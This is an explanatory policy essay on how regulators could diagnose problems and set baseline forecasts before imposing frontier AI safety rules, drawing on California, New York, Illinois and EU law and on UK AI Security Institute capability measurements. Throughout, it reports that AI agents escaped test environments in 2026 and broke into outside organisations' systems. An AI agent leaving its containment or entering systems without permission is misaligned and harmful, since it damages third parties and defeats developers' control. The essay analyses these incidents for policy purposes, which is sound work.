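# Diagnosing the problem and setting baseline metrics before mandating frontier AI safety rules

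## What it means to diagnose a problem before regulating

To diagnose a regulatory problem, officials try to establish what is going wrong, how often it happens, and what would happen without a new rule, before they order companies to do anything. The main product is a baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule, which officials use to measure the rule's effect. Regulators of roads and medicines have long done this, but the practice is new for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and there are few records to work from.

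The question became pressing in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) escaped the environments their developers had set up for tests and reached other people's systems. On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed stricter safety rules. The announcement, carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), cited "dozens of recent incidents" of this sort.

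The announcement gives no exact number of incidents, only "dozens", and it is not obvious what counts as one. If several hundred agents join in a single break-in, an analyst could count one incident, several hundred, or one for each organisation the agents entered. The number of test runs also matters, because two dozen escapes in a thousand runs would be a very different problem from two dozen in ten million.

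California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), and Newsom plans an executive order to prepare state agencies for AI safety laws before those laws pass (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). So a regulator at the end of 2026 has to decide what to require of developers without an agreed figure for how often the problem occurs.

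### A speed limit, before and after the count

Suppose a town council wants a lower speed limit on its main road. Its staff find 30 injury crashes in three years of police files, so their baseline is ten a year (these numbers are invented). Most of the crashes happened after dark at one junction with a broken street lamp, so speed may not be the main cause. In the problem statement, the staff explain who gets hurt, how, why it happens, and why the existing limit and drivers' own caution do not prevent it.

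A bypass will open next spring and should halve the road's traffic. If crashes fall in proportion, the road will have about five a year even without a new limit, so the baseline is five, not ten. If the staff then compare several options (a lower limit, a new lamp, a camera, nothing) and set out the costs and benefits of each, they have written a regulatory impact analysis.

Now suppose the council puts up the signs before it starts counting crashes. A year later it has recorded five crashes and has no earlier count to compare them with. The speed limit may have halved the number of crashes, the bypass may have done so, or the road may never have been dangerous.

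Acting before measuring is sometimes reasonable, though. If a school is about to open on that road, few parents would want to wait three years for the crash figures. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this problem in AI policy an evidence dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they move early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The dilemma is worse for AI than for roads because cars change little in three years, while AI incident data collected over that time would mostly describe models that developers have since replaced.

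The council also has to choose what to count. Injury crashes are an outcome metric, which measures the harm itself. Hours of police patrol and the share of drivers who keep to the limit are process metrics, which measure what people do to prevent the harm. Process metrics are easier to collect and change sooner, but their usefulness depends on whether the council is right about what causes the harm. If the broken lamp caused the crashes, every driver could obey the new limit and the number of crashes would barely change.

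For frontier AI, an outcome metric might be the number of outside systems that agents entered without permission, per thousand test runs. A process metric might be the share of developers who have published a safety plan. Existing law focuses mainly on process. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, identifies four duties common to all of them: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks of each model, and take steps to reduce them. All four concern what developers do, so a regulator could confirm that every developer had complied and still not know whether agents were entering outside systems without permission more or less often.

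### Which models and which records

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. A law needs a criterion that companies can check, and legislators have mostly settled on computing power. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs in training a model (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The European Union puts its heaviest duties on models from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

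Even the number of models above these thresholds is disputed. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* counts none above California's threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI as of May 2026, counts three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The CSIS count is better supported because it names the models, but it is probably also too low. All three models above 10^26 date from 2025. At least one later flagship has probably used as much computing power, but outsiders probably lack a good enough estimate to count it. A diagnosis based on "incidents per frontier model" would therefore lack an agreed number of models to divide by.

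The evidence for a diagnosis comes from incident reports, evaluations, audits and deployment records. Regulators can learn from an incident report that a particular harm or breach happened and roughly how, whether a developer filed the report with the state or a volunteer entered it in a public database. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do under set conditions, so they can reveal a danger before anyone gets hurt. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's practices or claims against stated criteria, which can establish whether the developer does what it promised. Deployment records are the logs that developers and users keep of what a model did in real use. They can show how many opportunities for harm there were, a number needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate.

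Access to these records is uneven. Under SB 53, developers publish their safety frameworks and a transparency report for each new frontier model. Incident reports and large developers' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and both are exempt from California's public records law. The Act does not require developers to report deployment logs. An official in that office could therefore attempt a diagnosis that no outside researcher could check, but would mostly lack the usage data needed to calculate how often incidents occur relative to use.

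### Statutes and agency rules

How much analysis a government must do before regulating depends on which part of it is acting. A legislature passes laws, called statutes. An agency issues binding rules, also called regulations, under a power that a statute gives it.

Many agencies must study a significant rule before issuing it. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993 required federal agencies to identify the problem they meant to address, assess its significance, and weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules. New York's administrative procedure law requires state agencies, with some exceptions, to publish a regulatory impact statement with a proposed rule. Legislatures generally have no such duty. Their staff often estimate what a bill will cost the treasury, and members can commission a fuller study, but they can also pass the bill without one.

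SB 53, for example, opens with sixteen legislative findings, among them that "there is concern" that advanced AI systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The findings contain no count of incidents, no estimate of how likely such an event is and no forecast of what would happen without the Act. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses nearly the same words about concern.

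Experts had partly diagnosed the problem before California legislated. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for a report on frontier AI policy. They delivered it in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. No law required them to diagnose the problem or quantify it.

States also differ in how they divide rulemaking between the legislature and agencies. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may write regulations only to accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. If the definition of a frontier model goes out of date, the Department of Technology can recommend a new one, but the legislature decides whether to adopt it. New York's bill creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to make rules more broadly, including rules that add reporting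 or publication requirements. New York could therefore add a reporting duty through an agency rule, which normally requires analysis, while California would ordinarily need another statute, which could pass without any.

### The main frontier AI laws and their dates

As of December 2026, four laws set most of the binding duties on frontier developers. The three American laws use the same 10^26 threshold and impose their most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

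- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary from the law firm Wiley.
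- Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit of compliance, the first such mandate in any state, as reported by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start only on 1 January 2028.
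- The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024; under its original timetable the chapter's duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the European Commission can enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

CSIS at one point gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53, but that is the date for New York and Illinois.

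### Justifying a rule and judging it

Officials use a baseline to justify a rule beforehand, and analysts use one to judge afterwards whether the rule worked. A figure good enough for the first purpose can be inadequate for the second. The town council could argue for its speed limit with a rough forecast of three to eight crashes a year, but to find out later whether the limit helped, it would need the police to have recorded crashes the same way throughout. If the new signs went up alongside a campaign urging drivers to report every scrape, the number of recorded crashes could rise even as the road became safer.

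Frontier AI laws carry this hazard because the statute meant to reduce incidents is often also the one that requires developers to report them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and from 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The state has no earlier official series of incidents that developers had to report under the same definition. If the second summary covers more incidents than the first, the increase might reflect more danger, better detection, or companies' greater familiarity with the reporting process.

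The same summaries could be more useful for the next law. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, and a California bill requiring outside audits could use the state's incident reports as its baseline. But legislators can introduce such bills weeks before California's first summary is due. The summary may also omit many of the 2026 escapes because the law defines a reportable incident narrowly. New York's first summary is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

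Illinois comes closest to collecting baseline data before regulating, perhaps by accident. Its incident-reporting duty starts in January 2027 and its audit duty a year later, so there will be twelve months of reports from before audits are required. Those reports will not provide an unregulated baseline, because the same developers will already be subject to California's and New York's laws. Brookings also points out that much of California's SB 53 codifies what the big companies already claimed to do voluntarily. If there are enough incidents to compare, the Illinois figures could help show what audits add to those laws and voluntary practices, but not what frontier AI regulation as a whole has achieved.

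## How regulators state the problem a rule is meant to solve

A regulatory impact analysis begins with a problem statement, and several governments specify what it must contain. In the United States, the main instruction is section 1(b)(1) of Executive Order 12866, which requires agencies to identify the problem and assess its significance. The order remains in effect, although *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) argues that newer orders have changed how agencies apply it.

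### The American instructions

Identifying a problem and assessing its significance are separate tasks. If investigators find that an AI agent under test entered a hospital's network, they have identified a problem. To assess its significance, officials would also need to know how many organisations this happens to and what it costs them.

*OMB Guidance Needs More Humility* (Dudley, 2023) notes that the same provision also directs agencies to look for failures of private markets or public institutions behind the problem. The government may therefore be at fault, for instance if an agency already has the power to act but lacks the staff. Under section 1(b)(2), agencies must then check whether existing law caused the problem or made it worse.

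Economists use "market failure" in a narrow sense. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for its own analysts, EPA (2024), define it as a case in which the free market allocates goods and services inefficiently. Common causes include externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction), market power, and information that only one side of a deal has. According to an earlier edition, EPA (2010), naming the cause is useful because the failure often suggests the remedy. A label may be enough if buyers cannot see a product's defect, but a label for buyers will do little if the product harms the neighbours.

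The Department of Transportation's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers to common questions, confirms that agencies may also cite some other compelling public need. An agency could justify an AI rule on national security grounds, for example, but it would still have to show that the problem exists and matters.

Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), contains more detailed instructions. The 2003 version is in force in 2026. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to reinstate it (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025). Under the 2003 text, an agency describes a market failure in words and, where feasible, in numbers. It also considers whether lawsuits, competition law or state governments could deal with the problem instead.

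The version of the circular affects how large a distant harm looks. Graham and Noe (2026), in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?*, explain that the 2023 circular converted future costs and benefits into present values using a single discount rate of 2% a year, while the 2003 circular uses 3% and 7%. Damage of $100 million in thirty years has a present value of about $55 million at 2%, but about $13 million at 7%. A regulator worried about an AI catastrophe decades away would have a weaker case under the 2003 circular, which is now in force, though Graham and Noe note that agencies may add results using a rate that declines over time.

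Graham and Noe, who served in the White House office that reviews draft rules, write that many agencies have long neglected the market-failure provision. They cite a survey of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013 in which agencies fully quantified costs and benefits for only two. But courts increasingly demand sound reasoning, so a federal AI rule with a vague problem statement might not survive a lawsuit even if White House reviewers approved it.

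Since January 2025, agencies have also had to repeal ten existing rules for each new one and offset the new rule's costs. Fraas and colleagues argue that this in effect makes agencies compare costs with savings instead of weighing benefits against costs. An agency that correctly diagnosed a severe AI problem would still have to find ten rules to repeal.

In *Rules for Robots*, a paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel argues that legislators should follow the same principles, although they are not required to. Under those principles, California's legislature would have had to say much more in SB 53 than that "there is concern" about catastrophic risk.

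### The European instructions

In its Better Regulation guidelines of November 2021, the European Commission asks its officials to describe the problem and its scale, and to trace its causes (which the guidelines call drivers) and its consequences for particular groups. The officials then judge how the problem is likely to evolve if the EU does nothing, which is the start of a baseline.

For frontier AI, one driver might be that a developer launches tests faster than its security staff can check the test environments. The problem would be that agents reach systems outside those environments, and the consequence would be that the owners of those systems pay for repairs or lose service. It is hard to predict how the problem will evolve, because agents are getting better at escaping while developers may also be getting better at containing them.

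The chain helps officials see where a rule would act. A rule requiring hospitals to restore their networks within a day would limit the consequences, but agents would escape just as often. Broughel compares this kind of rule to mopping a wet floor under a leaky roof.

The Commission also has to show why national governments could not solve the problem by themselves. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews draft impact assessments, can give a negative opinion and send a draft back. White House reviewers provide a comparable check on American agencies.

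### Four possible failures in frontier AI

Advocates of regulation most often cite harm to third parties, information that only developers hold, competitive pressure, and gaps in liability law. Each is a claim about causes, so evidence could count against it.

After the escapes of 2026, it became easier to argue that AI developers can harm third parties. When an agent under test enters another organisation's systems, the developer gets the test results, but the other organisation pays for the clean-up. As an invented example, suppose better isolation would cost a developer $1 million and prevent $3 million of damage, of which $2.5 million would fall on outsiders. The developer would spend $1 million to save itself $500,000, so it has a reason to decline, even though the developer and outsiders combined would be $2 million better off.

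This argument is weaker if developers already bear most of the damage by compensating victims, losing customers or having to stop work. Broughel thinks companies often have strong financial and reputational reasons to fix problems they cause. Officials could test this by comparing the developer's losses from each escape with everyone else's. If the developers' losses were about as large as the total damage, there would be little externality left to correct.

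Information problems are harder to judge because facts that developers hide are easy to confuse with facts that nobody knows. A developer can read its test logs and outsiders usually cannot, so customers, insurers and neighbouring companies cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. A disclosure rule would help with that. But if the developer has never checked whether its test environment is sealed, a disclosure rule will reveal little except that it hasn't checked, so the better remedy is to require the check.

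Evidence against the information argument would include insurers charging careless developers more even when developers had no legal duty to disclose, outside researchers finding most incidents before developers announced them, or developers routinely choosing to publish unflattering results. A few unflattering results would not settle the matter, since outsiders cannot tell what share of the bad results they represent.

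Competitive pressure can lead every company to do less safety work than it would like. Suppose two developers can each spend an extra month on testing. If both do, each earns 10 units of profit. If only one does, it earns 7 while its rival launches first and earns 12. If neither does, accidents damage the market and each earns 8. Each developer earns more by skipping the extra testing, whatever the other does (12 rather than 10, or 8 rather than 7), so both skip it and earn 8. A rule requiring both to do the extra testing would leave each with 10.

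These payoffs are also invented, and the real ones might differ. If customers pay more for a model with a good safety record, the extra month could be worth it even for a developer acting alone. Researchers could check how long developers tested each model and whether that time shrank when a rival was about to launch. If it didn't shrink, the argument would be much weaker. Researchers should also ask whether competition law discourages developers from agreeing on a common testing period, which would make existing law part of the problem.

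Liability law could in principle correct the first of these failures, since a developer that must pay for all the damage it causes has good reason to prevent it. But victims may not know which developer's agent entered their systems, and a catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay. After a near miss, usually nobody has a claim. The United States' main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, concerns intentional access, so it may not apply to a developer whose agent escaped unexpectedly.

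The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It compensates individuals for injury and for damage to their property or personal data, so a company whose servers an AI agent entered would generally have to rely on other law. If such companies were regularly winning damages under other law, and developers were isolating their agents better in response, the gap would be smaller than it looks. A small number of court rulings would not prove that the gap exists, because companies may settle privately.

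For escapes during tests, the third-party argument has the clearest support, because the victims had no part in the tests and could not have bargained for more protection. The competition argument is plausible but depends on data about testing time that developers mostly do not share. None of the four arguments shows how large the problem is.

### The Commission's 2021 diagnosis

The Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act, SWD(2021) 84, in April 2021 together with its proposal for the law. Officials listed six problems:

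- AI increased risks to people's safety and security.
- It increased the risk of violations of fundamental rights.
- Authorities lacked the powers, procedures and resources to enforce existing rules on AI.
- Businesses were unsure how existing law applied, which discouraged them from developing and using AI.
- Mistrust would slow AI development in Europe and make its economy less competitive.
- Differing national rules would split the single market.

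Only the first two problems are direct harms to people. The other four concern institutions and markets, so this diagnosis was partly about making AI easier to sell across Europe. Officials traced the problems to the technology's opacity, complexity, capacity to change after release, partly autonomous behaviour and dependence on data.

The assessment drew on published research, a study by outside consultants, and a 2020 public consultation that received 1,215 contributions. A consultation can show that many respondents share a worry but not how often the harm occurs, so the assessment had stronger evidence about what could go wrong and why than about how often it did.

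The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first draft a negative opinion in December 2020. Among other criticisms, the Board said the draft did not link the policy options closely enough to the problems and left unclear how the law would fit with a separate initiative on liability. The Commission revised the draft, and the Board gave it a positive opinion in March 2021. The criticism about liability turned out to matter because the Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but abandoned it in 2025, leaving the AI Act without one of the measures meant to accompany it.

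The assessment did not cover the duties on general-purpose models that now matter most for frontier developers, because the 2021 proposal did not include them. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, added these duties during negotiations, mostly after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and agreed on them in December 2023. Both institutions had promised in 2016 to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they considered it "appropriate and necessary". No published impact assessment appears to cover the duties as adopted, so even in a system that requires a diagnosis, the rules for the most powerful models apparently became law without a formal one.

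### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for advanced AI models and large computing clusters. It would have applied to companies that trained, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later used. They would have had to notify the bureau every quarter and answer questions about their security, their ownership of the trained models and the results of their safety tests.

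The bureau based the rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. It argued that the government needed to know which companies were developing such models, whether the models were safe and reliable enough for defence use, and how well the companies protected them against theft and attack. The problem the bureau described was therefore the government's lack of information. This is easier to demonstrate than a harm, because officials only have to show that they need certain facts and cannot get them. The claim could still have been wrong, for instance if developers were already voluntarily giving the same facts to other parts of the government.

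The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if all 15 reported. Even at an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, the total would be $1 million a year. Executive Order 12866 generally requires a full benefit-cost analysis for rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more, so the proposal was well below that level if only reporting costs are counted.

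The bureau proposed the rule to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau appears never to have issued a final rule. The government lost a possible source of data on frontier models about eighteen months before the escapes of 2026. Companies' answers to the proposal's questions about safety tests might have included some early records of agents leaving their test environments, but only if the companies had noticed such events and the bureau had asked about them.

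### Impact assessments that companies write

"Impact assessment" has a second meaning in AI policy. Some laws require a company to write one for an AI system it sells or uses, describing the system's purpose, its risks and what the company will do about them. The company writes this assessment because a rule already exists, so it does not test whether the rule was needed, unlike the regulatory impact analysis a government writes to decide whether a rule is worth having.

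Dean Ball, a policy writer, objects to impact assessments done by companies in Hyperdimensional's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*. His main example is Colorado's SB 205, an anti-discrimination law that had passed but not yet taken effect when he wrote. He accepts that an assessment can make sense for a bank that trains a simple model to predict whether loan applicants will repay. The model makes one kind of decision, the bank's past lending data may reflect discrimination, and the paperwork adds little to what the bank is already spending on the project.

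Ball thinks a general-purpose model is different because nobody can list its uses in advance. He imagines a dentist who asks a model for help with invoices and receives, within a minute, a plan to automate the office and a new pricing system. The pricing system could affect what some groups of patients pay, so the dentist must write an assessment of the model's intended uses before she tries it in her practice. But she cannot know those uses until she has tried it. Ball expects larger companies to respond by centralising decisions about AI, monitoring employees and avoiding changes to their plans.

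One reader commented on the essay that a dentist who rebuilt her business around a system she did not understand would be acting irresponsibly, and that having no required checks also seemed bad. Ball's case is a thought experiment about the many businesses that use AI, and it offers no data on how companies respond to such laws. It applies less directly to SB 53, which imposes duties on a small number of developers and focuses on catastrophic risks. Those developers still cannot foresee every use of a model, but they can describe the tests they run and how they contain agents during those tests.

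### Stating the problem before measuring it

William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, used the phrase "Ready! Fire! Aim!" for rules written before anyone understands the problem. Broughel applies the phrase to AI, where he argues that many proposals lack evidence of a problem and don't explain how the remedy would work. He would have regulators show a market failure by identifying it, proving that it is real and either severe or systemic, explaining what causes it, and supporting that explanation with evidence.

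Newsom's "dozens of recent incidents" would help show that the problem is real. Without the number of test runs, they would be weaker evidence that escapes are systemic, and they would not establish the cause. Broughel warns against picking a few isolated examples to justify regulation, but several dozen similar events in one year would be harder to dismiss as isolated.

Defenders of early action can reply that officials can state a problem precisely before they can quantify it. The 2003 circular calls for numbers only where they are feasible, and Broughel himself asks regulators to quantify uncertainty only as far as possible. The Transportation Department's April 2026 rule also lets officials omit a cost-benefit analysis if they give a reasoned explanation of why the expected impact or the safety need does not warrant one, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to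 Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

This reply is right about the order, since officials must decide which events to count before counting them. But they must still assess whether the problem is significant, because a precisely stated problem can be trivial.

"Frontier AI may escape control" shows what precision adds. As it stands, no observation could refute it. It does not identify a victim or a cause, and "escape" could mean anything from a blocked attempt to open a web page to a model that nobody can switch off. A regulator could replace it with something like this:

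> Developers test AI agents in environments that should be isolated from outside computer systems. Often, nobody independent of the test team has checked that isolation. Some agents leave these environments and enter systems whose owners did not agree to take part, and those owners bear the cost of investigation, repair and lost service. Developers check too little because checking delays their work and outsiders bear much of this cost. Current law requires safety plans and some incident reports, but not an independent check of isolation before a test begins.

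Each sentence of the statement makes a disputable claim. The harm falls on the owners of outside systems and on people who depend on them, such as a hospital's patients. The cause is the unverified isolation of test environments, which the statement attributes to an externality and to time pressure. The legal gap also seems real, since none of the three American laws appears to require an independent check before a test. Illinois's audits will examine compliance from 2028, but annual audits may miss environments that developers build between them.

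The main metric would be the number of outside systems that agents entered without permission per thousand test runs. To check the proposed cause, officials would also record the share of runs in environments that an independent party had verified as isolated. They could write the problem statement without either number, but they would need developers' records to calculate both.

If the diagnosis is right, agents should escape less often from verified environments than from unverified ones in similar tests. The tests must be similar because developers may verify the environments for their most dangerous tests first, and those tests could produce more escapes despite the checks. A mandate to verify isolation would probably achieve little if the escape rates turned out equal, or if investigators found that most agents had escaped through internet connections that developers had opened on purpose.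 In the second case, the cause would be how much access developers give agents under test, and a rule limiting that access would be a better remedy.

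## What a baseline is and how it differs from last year's figure

Suppose officials obtained developers' records and found that agents had entered ten outside systems in the past year. Ten would be a starting measurement. The baseline is a forecast of how many systems agents would enter next year if the government added no new rule, and it could be well above or below ten.

Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, an agency's baseline is its best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed action. Agencies may assume that the future will resemble the present where that is reasonable, as it often is for a settled industry. *Consumer's Guide to Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Dudley et al., 2017) lists the baseline third among ten things to check in an impact analysis, after the core problem and the alternatives.

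People also use "baseline" to mean a starting measurement, a target or a legal minimum standard. In the town with the dangerous junction, the starting measurement was ten crashes a year, and the baseline was five (after the bypass opened). A promise by the mayor to cut crashes to two would be a target, and a law requiring a working lamp at every junction would be a legal minimum standard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses the word in two other senses in its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its "human baselines" are the times that experts need to finish a task, and its "security baselines" are protections that organisations should already have.

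Confusing a baseline with a target can reverse the verdict on a policy. If the town had four crashes in the year after the new speed limit, a council that compared that number with the mayor's target of two would call the limit a failure, even though the forecast without the limit was five.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools. Analysts estimate it by comparing outcomes with and without the model, whereas a baseline is for comparing outcomes with and without the rule. Suppose an amateur has a 2% chance of breaking into a company with existing tools and a 3% chance with a new model (invented numbers). The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, which is the most that a rule covering only the new model can remove.

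The comparison also shifts as existing tools improve. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now match the hacking performance that closed models reached about four months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A closed model that adds a lot of risk in January may therefore add little by May, but the danger remains because the tools it is compared with have become more dangerous. A developer also cannot undo an open release, because users can remove the safeguards and keep copies on private systems that nobody monitors, as AISI points out.

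A regulator who compares each model only with the one before it can also miss a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten models in a row each add one point of risk, every release looks minor, even though the total has risen by ten points. Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would show the full increase.

Existing tools matter less for escapes during tests. When a test agent breaks into someone's system, the break-in usually would not have happened without the developer's test, so nearly all of the harm is additional.

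### Why a flat forecast fails for frontier AI

The number of incidents on record depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × detection probability

Officials who use last year's figure as the baseline assume that all three will stay the same, or that the changes will cancel out. For frontier AI, all three can change within months.

AISI's estimates of hacking ability illustrate how fast the middle term might move. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity task that a model can complete by itself, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a figure the UK government then publicised in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months.

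AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. After a year, that length would reach about 45 minutes if it doubled every eight months, and about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. An official who used the published figure to draft a forecast in December would have had half the right number by spring.

Then two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also warned that its curve describes past results and does not predict future ones. The February estimate didn't depend much on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. But the suite had just six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every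 time, so those tasks can't show how much better the next model is.

AISI does not appear to have published a newer doubling time. At the end of November 2026, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, about the prime minister's warning to Parliament, still gave doubling times of eight months and "under five months". It added that the strongest models since then were improving faster.

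The latest reading is a pass-or-fail result from AISI's hardest simulated company network, which took five months to build. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and progress still exceeded them.

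This test was easier than a real break-in. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result is strong evidence that capability rose, but it does not show how many more real incidents to expect.

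Other evaluators face the same difficulty. Writing for the research non-profit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR separately estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. An honest forecast would need an interval at least that wide.

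Exposure may be growing faster still. On an average day, each OpenAI researcher now directs AI agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. Inc. Russia took these figures from a letter that AISI sent to Burnham, and they are based on OpenAI's own data. If they are right, agent work per researcher has grown about twelvefold in under a year, and incidents would grow by the same factor if the rate per agent-hour stayed constant.

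The third term, detection, is the hardest to determine. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. But the count covers attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre, and victims may have become better at recognising AI's part in them or more willing to report it. The centre now advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

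Progress could also slow. AISI's *Technical primer* on the use of AI to build AI says there are reasons to expect either, and a forecast that extends the steepest recent curve for three years could be as wrong as a flat one. Officials would do better to publish dated low, middle and high forecasts and replace them every few months.

### Voluntary action belongs in the forecast

Companies would do some safety work without a new rule, so officials who leave that work out of the baseline will credit the rule with it. Companies have done a lot of this work since the escapes of 2026, though some of it is firmer than the rest.

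Some of it consists of new controls and pauses. In August, OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). In September, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, 2026). At least part of that work has presumably resumed, since OpenAI has now released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz calls the latest frontier model in *AI #197*. On 30 November, Anthropic said it was delaying the next stage of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

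A pause mostly changes exposure, and only temporarily. If a developer stopped all its agent runs for six weeks and did not reschedule them, its exposure for the year would fall by about 12%. If it only postponed the runs until later in the year, the total might not fall at all.

Outside scrutiny could last longer. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). OpenAI has now announced that it is allowing "at least some form" of them, as Mowshowitz puts it. METR has also spent months on a study at Anthropic with unusually deep access, which Cotra describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). But METR was studying how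 much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so its findings are of little use for forecasting escapes.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest promise and probably the hardest to forecast from. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The companies have had little more than two months to act on it, which is too short to tell whether it will reduce incidents.

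More voluntary measures are planned. Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring and transparency within weeks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

One reasonable approach is to include measures that are already running in the main forecast and put companies' promises in a second, more optimistic one. If a rule looks worthwhile against both forecasts, officials don't have to decide how far to trust the promises. If it looks worthwhile only against the first, the argument for it depends on companies breaking their promises, and officials should say so.

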